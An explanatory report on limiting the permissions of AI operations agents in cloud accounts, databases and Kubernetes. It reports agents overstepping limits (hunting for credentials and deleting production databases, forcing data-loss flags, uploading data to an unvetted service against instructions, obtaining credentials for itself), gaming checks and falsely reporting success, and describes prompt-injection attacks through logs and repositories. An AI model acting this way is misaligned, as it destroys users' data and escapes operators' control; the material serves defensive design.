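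The drive to finish a task is another cause. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 of the failures they studied to agents that pursued a visible sign of success, such as the disappearance of an error message, without solving the underlying problem. One agent commented out faulty code instead of repairing it. Another was debugging a request that the server had rejected as unauthorized. It searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and used them. PocketOS's agent did much the same with its Railway token.

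The most common cause Al Hasan and Biswas identified, present in 244 failures, was that the agent gave the user's constraint less weight than the main task. They inferred the causes from public reports, which rarely include a full record of the agent's actions, so the categories are better as descriptions of the agents' behaviour than as explanations of it.

Command-line tools can make the problem worse by telling the agent how to override a warning. Madden's promotional post for Prisma gives the example of Prisma's older tools, which were built for a person at a keyboard who would see a warning and decide whether to continue. Agents often run tools in a mode that doesn't allow questions, so the tool stops with an error instead. One such error read, "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to get the command to succeed is likely to add the flag.

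Madden says this is how a request to change one field in a database's structure ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's settings file pointed to production, and the tool did not check. This case is separate from the July 2026 deletion, in which Prisma's tool emptied the database without warning. Madden links to a public report on Claude Code's issue tracker, but the explanation of the agent's behaviour comes from Prisma and supports the company's argument that the tools are at fault.

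Prisma has since changed its tools. Version 6.15 blocks the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, unless a person has explicitly consented. Version 8 has no reset command, and when its update command runs unattended, it stops before destroying data and lists what would be lost. The agent can still accept those losses by adding a flag, but the flag now covers only what was listed. Version 8 also won't run a migration (a prepared change to the database's structure) unless the database is at the version the migration starts from. That would catch many mix-ups, but not if staging and production are at the same version.

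Prisma enforces these checks only inside its own tool. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

### Do newer models make enforcement unnecessary?

Teams may only need to wait if newer models make fewer mistakes. There is some evidence of improvement. Tang and colleagues found fewer problems per message developers sent over the period from February 2025 to April 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did better than the five earlier models in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

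Agents may be improving more slowly at following instructions than at coding. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, breaches of explicit constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the problems, while faulty code made up a shrinking share. A growing share of a falling total could still mean fewer breaches. Developers also switched tools and took on different work during the period, so the trend may not be due to the models alone.

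In *SABER*, Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and even the best committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. Every task contained a hazard, and some included instructions planted by an attacker, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. Newer models may do considerably better. But in the most recent result cited here, Sonnet 5.5 still caused harm in 12% of sessions, far too many for a team to rely on the model alone when a hazard is present.

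A lower error rate is still valuable. In most of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent wasted developers' time. Permissions can do little about an agent that misunderstands a request and writes the wrong code, but a better model helps. A better model also makes a disaster less likely, though, as Microsoft argues, no less damaging.

Suppose the theatre gives an agent 200 tasks a month and a key that can delete the orders, and the agent deletes them in one task out of 10,000. Over a year, or 2,400 tasks, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.9999^2,400, or about 21%. With a model that makes the mistake a tenth as often, the chance is about 2.4%. If the theatre then gives the agent ten times as many tasks, the chance returns to about 21%. A deletion destroys the same orders in all three cases. If the key works only in staging, the same mistake destroys made-up orders,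 and the theatre can keep selling tickets.

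## What does read-only access prevent, and what risks remain?

The agents at Replit and PocketOS could not have deleted anything with read-only credentials. Read-only access also suits diagnosis, which is usually the first job operations agents get. *AWS DevOps Agent*, an issue of the AWS Fundamentals newsletter for AWS users, describes a typical incident in which engineers take two hours to find a renamed database field and five minutes to fix it. An agent can do the two-hour search without permission to change anything. If its diagnosis is wrong, the team loses time, and it can lose more if someone follows the agent's advice.

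AWS DevOps Agent could open tickets and support cases, but it could not change a customer's resources until 25 August 2026, when AWS's *What's new* (2026) announced that the agent could make changes at an operator's request. Azure SRE Agent investigates on its own but needs approval before it changes anything, and Microsoft blocks it from deleting.

### Read-only in a cloud account, a cluster and a database

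A "read-only" cloud role may let its holder read only settings, or customers' data as well, depending on which calls to the provider its policy allows. For example, one AWS call returns a database's size, version and status, but not its rows, which require the database's own login. With other calls, the holder can read stored data directly, such as files in S3 or records in DynamoDB.

In Kubernetes, which runs applications in containers across a group of machines, a role lists kinds of object and the verbs allowed on them. A read-only role allows only "get", "list" and "watch". The built-in "view" role can read most objects and the containers' logs, but not Secrets, the objects that hold passwords, because anyone who read them could log in as the application. If a team writes its own role with "get" on everything, an agent with that role can read Secrets too.

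A read-only login to a database such as PostgreSQL can select rows from certain tables, or only certain columns, but cannot insert, update or delete rows. It also must not own the tables, because an owner can drop them. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes a session read-only, but an agent can turn it off from within the session, so the setting does not reliably prevent writes.

### What AWS DevOps Agent can read

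The May version of AWS Ops Agent's default read policy covers more than a hundred services (AWS, 2026). It lets the agent look up the settings of servers, databases and networks, search logs, and see who did what in the account. It does not give the agent permission to decrypt data or to read stored files, DynamoDB records or the values in AWS's password store, Secrets Manager.

Some of the permitted calls can still return secrets. One returns the configuration of a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), including the function's environment variables, where programmers often put passwords. Another returns values from Parameter Store, where applications keep their settings.

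Customers can replace the default policy with a narrower one. AWS gives example policies that allow access to only a few services, only functions whose names begin with "production-", only servers tagged as production, or only two US regions. Not every AWS call supports limits by name or tag, and some listing calls show either every resource or none, so a team has to test what its policy allows.

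AWS also sets its own limit on the agent's permissions. When the agent takes on the customer's role, AWS attaches a session policy, a second list of permissions, and a call succeeds only if both the role and the session policy allow it. If a customer gives the read role permission to shut down servers, the agent still can't do it, because the session policy doesn't include that permission.

Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, tested AWS's ceiling on the agent's permissions by attaching full administrator rights to its role. The agent was asked to count the events in a log with Athena, a service that runs database queries over stored files. The ceiling had blocked calls to look up a table's description in June, but those calls worked in July, and Athena scanned about 6.25 gigabytes in 68.5 seconds. The query then failed because the ceiling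 did not allow it to save its result to a storage bucket, even though the role's administrator rights did. This was one query in one account, but it shows AWS's ceiling blocking a write when the customer had set no limit.

The ceiling limits the agent even when customers grant it too many permissions, but AWS can raise it. The default policy went through nine versions between 26 March and 2 July, and Takayama's list of the changes contains no removals. The additions included access to security findings, individual log events and cost reports, as well as many calls that describe data tables. The 24 June version also moved the policy's write actions into a separate section, so the "read" policy had never been purely read-only. In May, for instance, it included permission to open a support case.

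When AWS updates one of its managed policies, any role that uses it automatically gains the new permissions. A customer that wants a fixed list of permissions has to write its own policy.

The optional permissions grew as well, from two services in May to five in late June and eight by the end of July. Several of them expose the contents of stores and not just their settings:

| Optional permission, July 2026 | What the agent can then read |
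|---|---|
| S3 objects | Stored files, such as exports, uploads and old logs |
| DynamoDB items | Application records, which may include customers' details |
| Systems Manager parameters | Settings that applications keep in Parameter Store |
| Decryption with AWS's key service | Encrypted files and other objects that the agent can also reach |
| Athena queries | Answers computed from large collections of stored files |
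| Support communications | The customer's correspondence with AWS Support |

The table lists permission to fetch parameter values one at a time as optional, but the default policy in May already included a call that fetches several at once.

In May, AWS described the ceiling as "the maximum the agent can ever do", but on 5 August it raised the ceiling to everything in its general ReadOnlyAccess policy, plus decryption and starting or stopping Athena queries. Customers still have to enable the added permissions themselves.

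The separate role for approved changes has much broader permissions. Its default policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action on every resource outside nine services that manage identities and accounts. Once a customer enables that role, the read policy no longer covers everything the agent might do.

### Secrets and personal data

During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a credential that somebody had left in a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The agent had only read a file it was allowed to read and written up what it found, but the secret was now also in an investigation summary and a memory store. Microsoft points out that nobody's procedure for replacing leaked credentials covers either place.

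Microsoft's remedy is to scrub secrets from tool output before it reaches the model. The company was still testing this internally when it described the incident. A scrubber can remove only the secrets it recognizes. Cloud keys are easy to spot because they have a distinctive format, but a scrubber may miss a password such as "matinee2019" in the middle of a sentence because it looks like ordinary text. Scrubbing can also hide the cause of an outage when the application is using the wrong password. Replacing each secret with a consistent label avoids this, because the agent can tell that two passwords differ without seeing either.

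Personal data needs the same care. AWS says its agent does not filter personal information out of its summaries and chat replies, and advises customers to redact such information before it reaches the logs. This also keeps it out of the copies the agent makes later. AWS keeps a journal of the agent's reasoning that the agent cannot alter, which is useful for audits but means the agent can't remove a customer's address after quoting it there.

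In Microsoft's other incident, an agent received an alert with a screenshot attached. It had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text that came back. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was a test image, so no customer data leaked, but a real one could have left customer data in the logs of a company that nobody had vetted.

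Read-only permissions would not have prevented the upload, because it changed nothing in production. Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine and blocks outbound traffic to any address not on an approved list. The block is enforced outside the virtual machine, so the agent can't change it. An agent can still try to use the text-recognition service, but its request won't reach the service.

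Customers should check whether their agent's outbound traffic is blocked. Microsoft's engineers say it is blocked by default, but Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* says the agent can reach any internet address by default. The two accounts may describe different versions of the product. The documentation describes a stricter mode that limits the agent to a list of permitted web addresses. For production systems at large companies, it recommends sending all traffic through the customer's own network and firewall.

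Even the strictest mode has gaps. During the preview, traffic from connectors, which link the agent to outside services, still crosses the public internet. Administrators can also exempt code repositories and package registries, because those services change their network addresses too often for a simple firewall to track. Microsoft calls such exemptions a temporary aid. Data can also leak through an approved address. For example, an agent allowed to post to a public code-hosting site can post a customer's details there.

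AWS offers a similar sandbox for code that its agent writes during investigations. By default, it can contact only AWS's own services, and AWS limits the sandbox's calls to read-only operations. These restrictions do not apply to the model, which must receive the data to analyse it. AWS processes requests from the European Union within the EU, but it may process requests from Singapore, Mumbai or São Paulo anywhere in the world. A customer's own rules about which regions may handle its data do not apply to this processing.

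### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

A stranger can get text to the theatre's agent without breaking into any system. The checkout page has a field for the customer's name. If an order fails, the application may write the name to its error log, which an agent investigating failed orders will read. A customer who types an instruction into the field is attempting prompt injection. An attacker can also use support tickets and the labels on cloud resources this way.

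Text that a read-only agent reads can still direct it to unrelated data, which then leaks if the agent can reach an outside address or post publicly. The text can also suggest a false cause and a harmful repair. Microsoft mentions a coding agent that someone steered into reading its own environment variables, which held a working key. The attack needed only the ability to read a file, and it would not have exposed the key if the key had been in a proxy outside the agent's reach.

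AWS protects against injected instructions partly by limiting its agent's ability to write and the permissions of its roles. It also uses models with classifiers that try to detect these instructions, but its security page gives no success rate for them. AWS makes customers responsible for connecting only trusted data and for limiting who can write to it. A public website can't fully do this, because strangers supply much of the text in its logs. The theatre can reduce the risk by logging an order number instead of whatever the customer typed.

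Customers can connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to an agent, but AWS warns that these may lack the controls that AWS's tools have. If one of them can send email, an attacker could use injected text to make the agent email data out, even if every cloud permission is read-only.

Accidents far outnumber prompt injections among the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. But their collection includes only incidents that became known, and people may not notice when an agent leaks a few records while the service keeps running.

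### Reads that cost money or change something

An agent with read-only access can still run up costs. Since June, AWS DevOps Agent has used Athena for stored logs larger than one gigabyte when a search of AWS's logs times out. Athena usually costs about $5 per terabyte scanned, so a successful query the size of Takayama's would cost about three cents. A search through 20 terabytes would cost $100, and an agent may try several versions of a query before one returns a useful answer. In May, AWS added a check that stops the agent from repeating an identical failing call.

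At a small company, the extra load from an agent's queries is likely to matter more than their cost. If checkout is already slow, an agent that searches every reservation in the live database will slow it further. Running those searches on a read replica, a continuously updated copy of the database, keeps them from slowing checkout.

Other operations sound like reads but change something. Receiving a message from Amazon's queue service hides it from other programs, for 30 seconds by default, so an agent that inspects the theatre's queue of ticket emails this way delays them. In PostgreSQL, a select command can call a stored function, and some functions run with the rights of their creator, which may include deleting rows. Any login can run a new function unless the team withdraws that permission. Older versions of Kubernetes let some clients open a command line inside a container with only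 the "get" permission, because the connection began as a GET web request.

A call's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does, as the Prisma deletion in July also showed. A team has to check what each call does on the system that runs it, and test it on a copy of that system if the documentation is unclear.

### What narrow access can hide

Any permission that a team withholds may be one the agent needs to find the cause of a problem. AWS warns that an agent with too little access may miss faults in the supporting infrastructure, such as networks, load balancers and the permissions themselves. The application map can add to the confusion by showing a database whose details the agent's role can't read.

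According to AWS's product page, engineers at Western Governors University used the agent to analyse a service disruption and resolved it in 28 minutes, against an estimated two hours without it. The cause was in the configuration of a Lambda function. The call that returns this configuration also returns the function's environment variables, so a team that blocked the call to protect passwords would have hidden the fault from the agent. Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, reports solving a problem in 20 to 30 minutes that would have taken one to two hours. The agent traced the fault to new code that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database, which would have been hard without access to the code.

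AWS chose these customers, and both comparisons are based on estimates. Neither company repeated an investigation with narrower access, so the stories show what the agent needed in those two cases but not how often a restriction makes an agent fail.

The theatre can often avoid the choice by storing a function's password in Secrets Manager and keeping only the password's name in the function's configuration, which the agent can then read safely. Removing permissions because nobody has used them recently is riskier. AWS recommends a tool that compares a role's permissions with its past activity and suggests a smaller set. After three quiet months, that set might leave out permission to read network settings, which the agent needs only in the rare outage that starts with those settings.

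Broad access to settings, measurements and redacted logs is usually worth the risk, because most investigations rely on them. Broad access to customers' records and stored files is harder to justify, because they are more sensitive and the agent can often learn what it needs to know about them from an error message.

### A read policy for the ticket shop

For an agent that investigates slow or failed checkouts, the theatre could start with these limits:

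| System | What the agent may read | What the theatre withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Settings, status and activity history in the region the theatre uses | Stored files, backup contents, secret values and decryption |
| Logs and measurements | Application logs with personal details already removed, error rates and response times | Raw logs that contain what customers typed |
| Database | Order times, order status and seat numbers, on a read replica | Names, email addresses and payment details; stored functions; any login to the live database |
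| Source code | The repository and the list of recent releases | Permission to push code or start a release |
| Network | The theatre's monitoring service and the AWS services it uses | Every other outside address |

If the theatre moves to Kubernetes, it can add the built-in "view" role, which has no access to Secrets.

Transactions blocking each other on the live database are a common cause of slow checkouts, but a replica doesn't show which ones are involved. The agent can use its cloud role to get the waiting times from AWS's database monitoring. The theatre should also set a time limit in the tool that sends queries to the replica, because a program with a direct connection can change PostgreSQL's own limit.

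Before the agent starts work, an engineer uses its credentials to try to add an order, read a secret and contact an outside website. All three attempts should fail. The agent's reports should list every call that a system blocked during an investigation, so that an engineer can run the missing check or decide whether to widen the access policy.

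## Whose identity and credentials should an operations agent use?

The theatre's read policy restricts the agent only while it uses the identity the policy covers. If an engineer starts the same agent on a laptop that holds an administrator's key, the agent can use that key to delete the orders. The theatre has to decide whether the agent will present an engineer's credentials, its own, or a combination of the two.

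In its security guidance for companies that run agents, Microsoft (2026) says that teams consistently fail to settle whose identity and credentials an agent should use. They discover the problem during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorized it or under which role.

### Borrowing an engineer's credentials

Borrowing an engineer's credentials needs no set-up. It also keeps the engineer from gaining extra rights through the agent, because the agent can do only what the engineer already could. But an engineer's rights cover a whole job, and most tasks need only a fraction of them.

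*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs in with an older type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. Attackers can exploit the extra access: in one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of its user's private repositories.

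Outside services can't tell the agent from the engineer either, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation, so they can't apply stricter rules to the agent. If the agent misbehaves, revoking its credentials also locks out the engineer.

### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent identity is an account or role that a team issues to the agent itself. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose. The account stays in place so the team can review or disable it, while any extra permissions expire.

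According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, Azure creates a managed identity for each agent, which is an account whose secrets Azure looks after. The identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it resource groups, which are sets of related cloud resources. The customer then chooses a Reader level for diagnosis or a Privileged level that can also make changes. The Reader level is not strictly read-only, because it includes a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings. Customers can add individual roles later, but they can remove access only by removing a whole resource group.

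An agent's permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad reader role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it even broader access instead of redesigning the role. Access to email, files, tickets or source code may look harmless on its own, but an agent with access to all four can move data between them.

Systems that manage agent identities have their own weaknesses. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, each agent identity has its own permissions, but a shared "blueprint" holds the credentials. Compass Security warns that a stolen blueprint credential may expose every agent identity created from that blueprint. Microsoft also cautions that Entra allows every token request from an agent identity by default, so an administrator has to add a policy to block unapproved requests.

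### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can do things that some of its users can't. Suppose a box-office clerk has no access to the theatre's refund records, but the shared agent does, because it investigates failed refunds. The clerk asks the agent for last month's refunds and gets them, because the database checks only the agent's login. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

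The problem is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case of a Fortran compiler that could write statistics to a protected folder, which also held a billing file. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file using a permission the user did not have.

Agents recreate the conditions for this mistake. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that one party may request a task, another choose the action, a third hold the credentials and a fourth receive the request. They count prompt injection as a variant of the mistake, because the stranger who wrote the injected text gains the authority of the user whose task the agent is doing.

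Users and agents can also borrow authority indirectly. Microsoft warns that a low-privilege user can teach a shared agent something that it stores in memory and later applies in an administrator's session. An agent can also ask another agent to do something it isn't permitted to do itself, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the second agent may accept the request as a legitimate instruction.

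Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent sets up each session before the model starts reasoning, using the caller's role to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available. At the theatre, the clerk's session would have no tool for reading refunds.

### Combining the two identities

With on-behalf-of access, a named person delegates permissions to the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a token that identifies both the person and the agent, so the receiving service can check both.

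The safest way to combine a person's rights with an agent's is to allow only actions that both may take and the current session allows. If P is the set of actions the person may take, A the set the agent may take and S the set the session allows, the effective permission is P ∩ A ∩ S.

Suppose a junior engineer asks the theatre's agent to investigate slow checkouts, in a session that covers only the ticket shop and ends after 30 minutes:

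| Action | Engineer | Agent | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket shop's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the ticket shop's refund records | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a backup of the ticket shop | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the payroll system's logs | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The engineer can't use the agent to see refunds, and the agent can't use the engineer's right to delete backups. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to longer chains of delegation, where each party can reduce the permissions it passes on but not expand them. Intersecting the user's and agent's permissions removes nothing, however, if an administrator starts an unrestricted session with an agent that also has administrator rights.

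An agent that acts "on behalf of" a user can gain the user's permissions in addition to its own, rather than being limited to the permissions they share. Azure SRE Agent tries its own identity first. If that identity lacks a permission, the agent asks a person to authorize the action with their credentials. An agent with the Reader role can restart a service this way and then return to its own identity. Microsoft lets only the agent's administrators authorize such a request, and only with a work or school account. A team that uses this feature should not treat the agent's own role as the upper limit on what it can do.

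### The life of a short-lived credential

Instead of holding every permission it might need, an agent can start with a small set and receive more when a task calls for it. A credential for the theatre's agent might go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to read the order-status table while it investigates slow checkouts.
2. An issuer, a program outside the agent's control, compares the request with limits that the theatre set in advance, and refuses anything beyond them.
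3. The issuer signs a token that states who may use it, which service should accept it, what it permits and when it expires.
4. A tool presents the token with each request, and the database's gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted action.
5. The agent gives the token up or the token expires, and the agent is left with its original permissions.

Expiry makes old credentials useless, but it doesn't make up for a broad scope. The token that PocketOS's agent found was long-lived, and it wouldn't have worked if it had expired. But the deletion took nine seconds, so the agent could have done the same damage with a 15-minute token that hadn't yet expired.

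An agent can also hold a permission it no longer needs until the token expires. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting over from one file to another. The agent needs the second file only during that step, so the system should grant access when the step begins and revoke it when the step ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a change of permissions must interrupt a running task, which can't happen if the system checks permissions only when the task starts.

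### Cutting the scope

A team can limit a credential by resource, action, environment and session. For example, a credential might let the theatre's agent read only the order-status table, only in staging, and only for one investigation. Limits can also apply to rows of data. In an example from Microsoft, a token contains a customer number and a region. The tool server uses these values to filter its results, so the agent sees only that customer's stock in that region, whatever it asks for.

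A narrowly scoped login restricts an agent only if the system behind it checks the scope again. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that logs in to an MCP server gets access to every tool on that server, with no separate check for each one. Microsoft therefore advises every service to check the agent's role and scope on each call instead of relying on an earlier check.

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, offers four kinds of access:

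| Railway credential | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all the user's workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth login | Whatever the user grants to an outside application |

PocketOS's agent found an account token, the easiest kind to create. A broad token is also tempting because it always works, while a narrow token with the wrong scope causes an error that somebody has to investigate. The person creating the token sees that error right away but may never notice the extra access a broad token gives. A better default would be to issue the narrowest token and require a deliberate step to widen it.

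Railway's newer MCP server comes closer to this. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the server issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

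### Microsoft's network-operations system

In the system that Malik and colleagues built for Microsoft's cloud networks, each operation carries a compound identity made up of the delegating person's token, the agent's own identity and details of the current job, such as the incident and its time limits. The system allows only what all three permit. It checks that the identity is valid, then applies five layers of permission, any of which can refuse the request:

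| Layer | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a certain security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the service that reaches devices |
| Function | The agent may look up a device but not change its settings |
| Parameter | The agent may ask only about datacentres whose names match a list |
| Context | The agent may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

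Most refusals came from the parameter layer. Without it, an agent with permission to look up devices could list the entire network. The team responsible for each tool writes that tool's policy and changes it through reviewed pull requests. After Microsoft handed policies over to these teams in the fourth month, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8.

The system has three tiers of elevation. Standard permissions have no time limit and let agents read and diagnose. Temporary elevation lasts up to eight hours and covers configuration changes, which an agent can make only through a playbook. Each write to production needs approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

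Over eight months, the system covered more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 people. It blocked all 47 detected escalation attempts and recorded no unauthorized writes, but it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. An authorization check took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

All six authors work at Microsoft and evaluated their own system, without a comparison group. They mention thousands of operations a day in their summary but report 450 in their results. At 450, a 0.3% error rate would mean one or two wrongful refusals a day. "No unauthorized writes" also excludes mistaken writes that the rules permitted. Refusals fell over the eight months. Malik and colleagues attribute this to agents learning their limits, but the tool teams were also changing the policies during that time.

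The design requires the delegating person to have an active session, which is a drawback for operations work. If the theatre's checkout fails at 3 a.m. and nobody is logged in, the agent has no delegated rights. The theatre could let the agent investigate under its own read-only identity at night and wake an engineer for anything more.

### Using a credential without holding it

Even a narrow, short-lived token is at risk while the agent's code can read it. Azure SRE Agent avoids this with a credential proxy, which Microsoft built after an agent in an early test obtained and stored new credentials for itself.

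When a tool in the agent's virtual machine, such as Git, requests a credential, it receives a handle, a stand-in string that is useless elsewhere. The tool includes the handle in the request it sends through the proxy, which sits outside the machine, checks the handle and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the theatre's agent gets a handle to push a branch to the ticket shop's repository, it can't use that handle on another repository or to push a second time.

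The real credential never enters the virtual machine, so the agent can't save it to a file or quote it in a report. Ordinary tools work without modification because they still request credentials in the usual way. If PocketOS had used this arrangement, the agent would have had no Railway token to find unless someone had left one on the machine another way.

The proxy can't detect when a permitted operation is a mistake, and it covers only the requests that pass through it. Microsoft says it recently closed a gap that let the agent carry out an action through one channel after the system had blocked that action in another. It also found that an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after a customer had connected it. Microsoft's account explains the design but gives no failure rates.

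### Permissions computed for each task

The narrowest arrangement gives an agent a new set of permissions for each task, so a person or program has to know what the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that those needs depend on the agent's plan. The theatre's agent could look for the cause of slow checkouts in customers' orders or in response times, and only the first plan exposes personal data.

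*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) compared a broad access token with three kinds of narrow authorization. Five small language models worked on 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read text that contained a planted instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and sent it unchanged to the service under each type of authorization. With the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With narrow authorization, none did, and the service still allowed every permitted request.

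The service alone prevented the harm, and the models were no more resistant to the planted instructions. Hagverdiyev had also written the correct permissions for every task by hand, which made a result of zero likely. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the task.

Language models are less reliable at writing the permissions themselves. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, researchers gave models 120 command-line tasks and asked which files an agent would need to read, change or run. Leading models often left out necessary files and granted access to sensitive ones that the task didn't require. With more reasoning, each model only made its own kind of error more consistently. Results improved when the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then checked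 each item.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of automatic permissions using 600 synthetic tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 risk-weighted permissions. Each department had a fixed ceiling on access, and a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, predicted which permissions each task needed. The ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions compared with granting everything. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions the system should have kept.

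On the 100 test tasks, a small model trained for the job withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. When Noyan combined the small model with the department ceilings, its rate rose to 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 90%, meaning nine in ten of the permissions it granted were needed. No setting met both conditions. At the theatre's 200 tasks a month, a rate of 23% would leave 46 tasks short of a permission, and engineers would soon be tempted to give the agent broad access again. All the test tasks were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle an attacker who altered a task's description.

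Microsoft's 0.3% counts single operations, while Noyan counts whole tasks, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. If a task takes 20 operations and each has an independent 0.3% chance of being wrongly refused, about 6% of tasks will have at least one wrongful refusal. Microsoft's rules also come from teams that know their own tools, so they don't have to be predicted each time from a sentence or two of text.

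Teams can also train agents to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 practice tasks. The share of test runs in which it finished the task but used more authority than necessary fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. That result came from the best of three training runs, and the other two did clearly worse on a shorter test. Tu and Tu recommend using the training in addition to permission checks, because the model still oversteps occasionally.

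A team can test a permission classifier without stopping any work by running it in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which logs a problem but lets the task continue. After a month, the theatre would know how many of its tasks the classifier would have stopped. During that month, permissions written by hand by its engineers would still limit the agent.

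## What can an organization forbid for every agent, whatever its credentials?

If the theatre's agent gets an administrator's key, the limits on its role no longer restrict it. It could also remove other limits in the same cloud account, because an administrator can usually edit permissions.

An organization-wide guardrail is a cloud policy, set above the account level, that limits every identity it covers. Suppose the theatre uses one to forbid everyone in its production account from deleting a database. It manages the policy from a separate account, so an administrator in the production account can't change it. An agent that tries to delete a database gets an error whichever of the production account's keys it uses, so the theatre doesn't have to guess which keys an agent might find.

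The three largest clouds arrange resources in a tree. An AWS organization contains accounts, optionally grouped into organizational units. Azure has management groups, subscriptions and resource groups, and Google Cloud has an organization, folders and projects. A policy attached at one level normally applies to everything below it.

### Limits on identities and limits on resources

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes a type of policy that sets the maximum permissions of every user and role in an account but doesn't grant any. If an SCP blocks an action, an identity with full administrator rights can't take it, and neither can the root user, the login that comes with the account and otherwise has full access. Customers create ordinary roles for AWS DevOps Agent, so SCPs also limit its elevated role, whose default policy allows almost everything.

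SCPs restrict only an organization's own identities, not outsiders. If the theatre lets its accountant's AWS account open a storage bucket, the theatre's SCPs have no effect on an agent in the accountant's account. To restrict that agent, the theatre needs a resource control policy (RCP), which limits what anyone may do to the organization's resources.

RCPs cover only some services. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* includes S3, DynamoDB and Secrets Manager but not RDS, AWS's managed database service. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a page by the security vendor Native, listed 44 supported entries on 11 August 2026, still without RDS. SCPs narrow this gap because they limit roles in the theatre's account, and an outsider normally has to take on one of those roles before deleting an RDS database.

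A permissions boundary, set inside the account, caps the permissions of a single user or role. It is useful when an agent is allowed to create other identities, since it could otherwise create one more powerful than itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator lets a colleague create users only if each one has a particular boundary. She also forbids him to remove boundaries or edit the policies that define them. When he forgets to attach the boundary, his request to create the user fails. The same rules would work for an agent that sets up roles for new services.

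Azure's main guardrails protect resources. Azure Policy checks resource configurations regardless of who made a change, according to Microsoft. Its denyAction effect blocks requests to delete the resources it covers. In Microsoft's example, a rule protects every database account tagged as production and also stops anyone from deleting a resource group that contains one.

Azure also has resource locks, which apply to all users. One kind prevents deletion, and the other also prevents changes. An administrator can put a lock on a subscription, a resource group or a single resource, but not on a management group, so a company with many subscriptions has to lock each one.

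Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes rules that stop chosen identities from using chosen permissions, whatever roles those identities hold. In one example, only a group of project administrators can delete projects tagged as production. If Google Cloud can't evaluate a rule's condition, it applies the denial.

A principal access boundary limits which resources an identity can reach. A team can apply one to all the agent identities in a project, so the theatre could confine its staging agents to the staging project even if someone later gave them a role in production. But Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* warns that an identity with several boundaries can reach the resources listed in any of them, so a second boundary that lists production would let an agent with a production role reach it. The boundary also wouldn't restrict an agent that used an engineer's login, unless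 the theatre had applied one to its engineers.

Organization policies restrict how anyone may configure a resource. For instance, they can limit where new resources are located or prevent teams from creating service accounts, the accounts that programs use. According to Google Cloud, these policies usually aren't retroactive, so a ban on new service accounts leaves the existing ones working.

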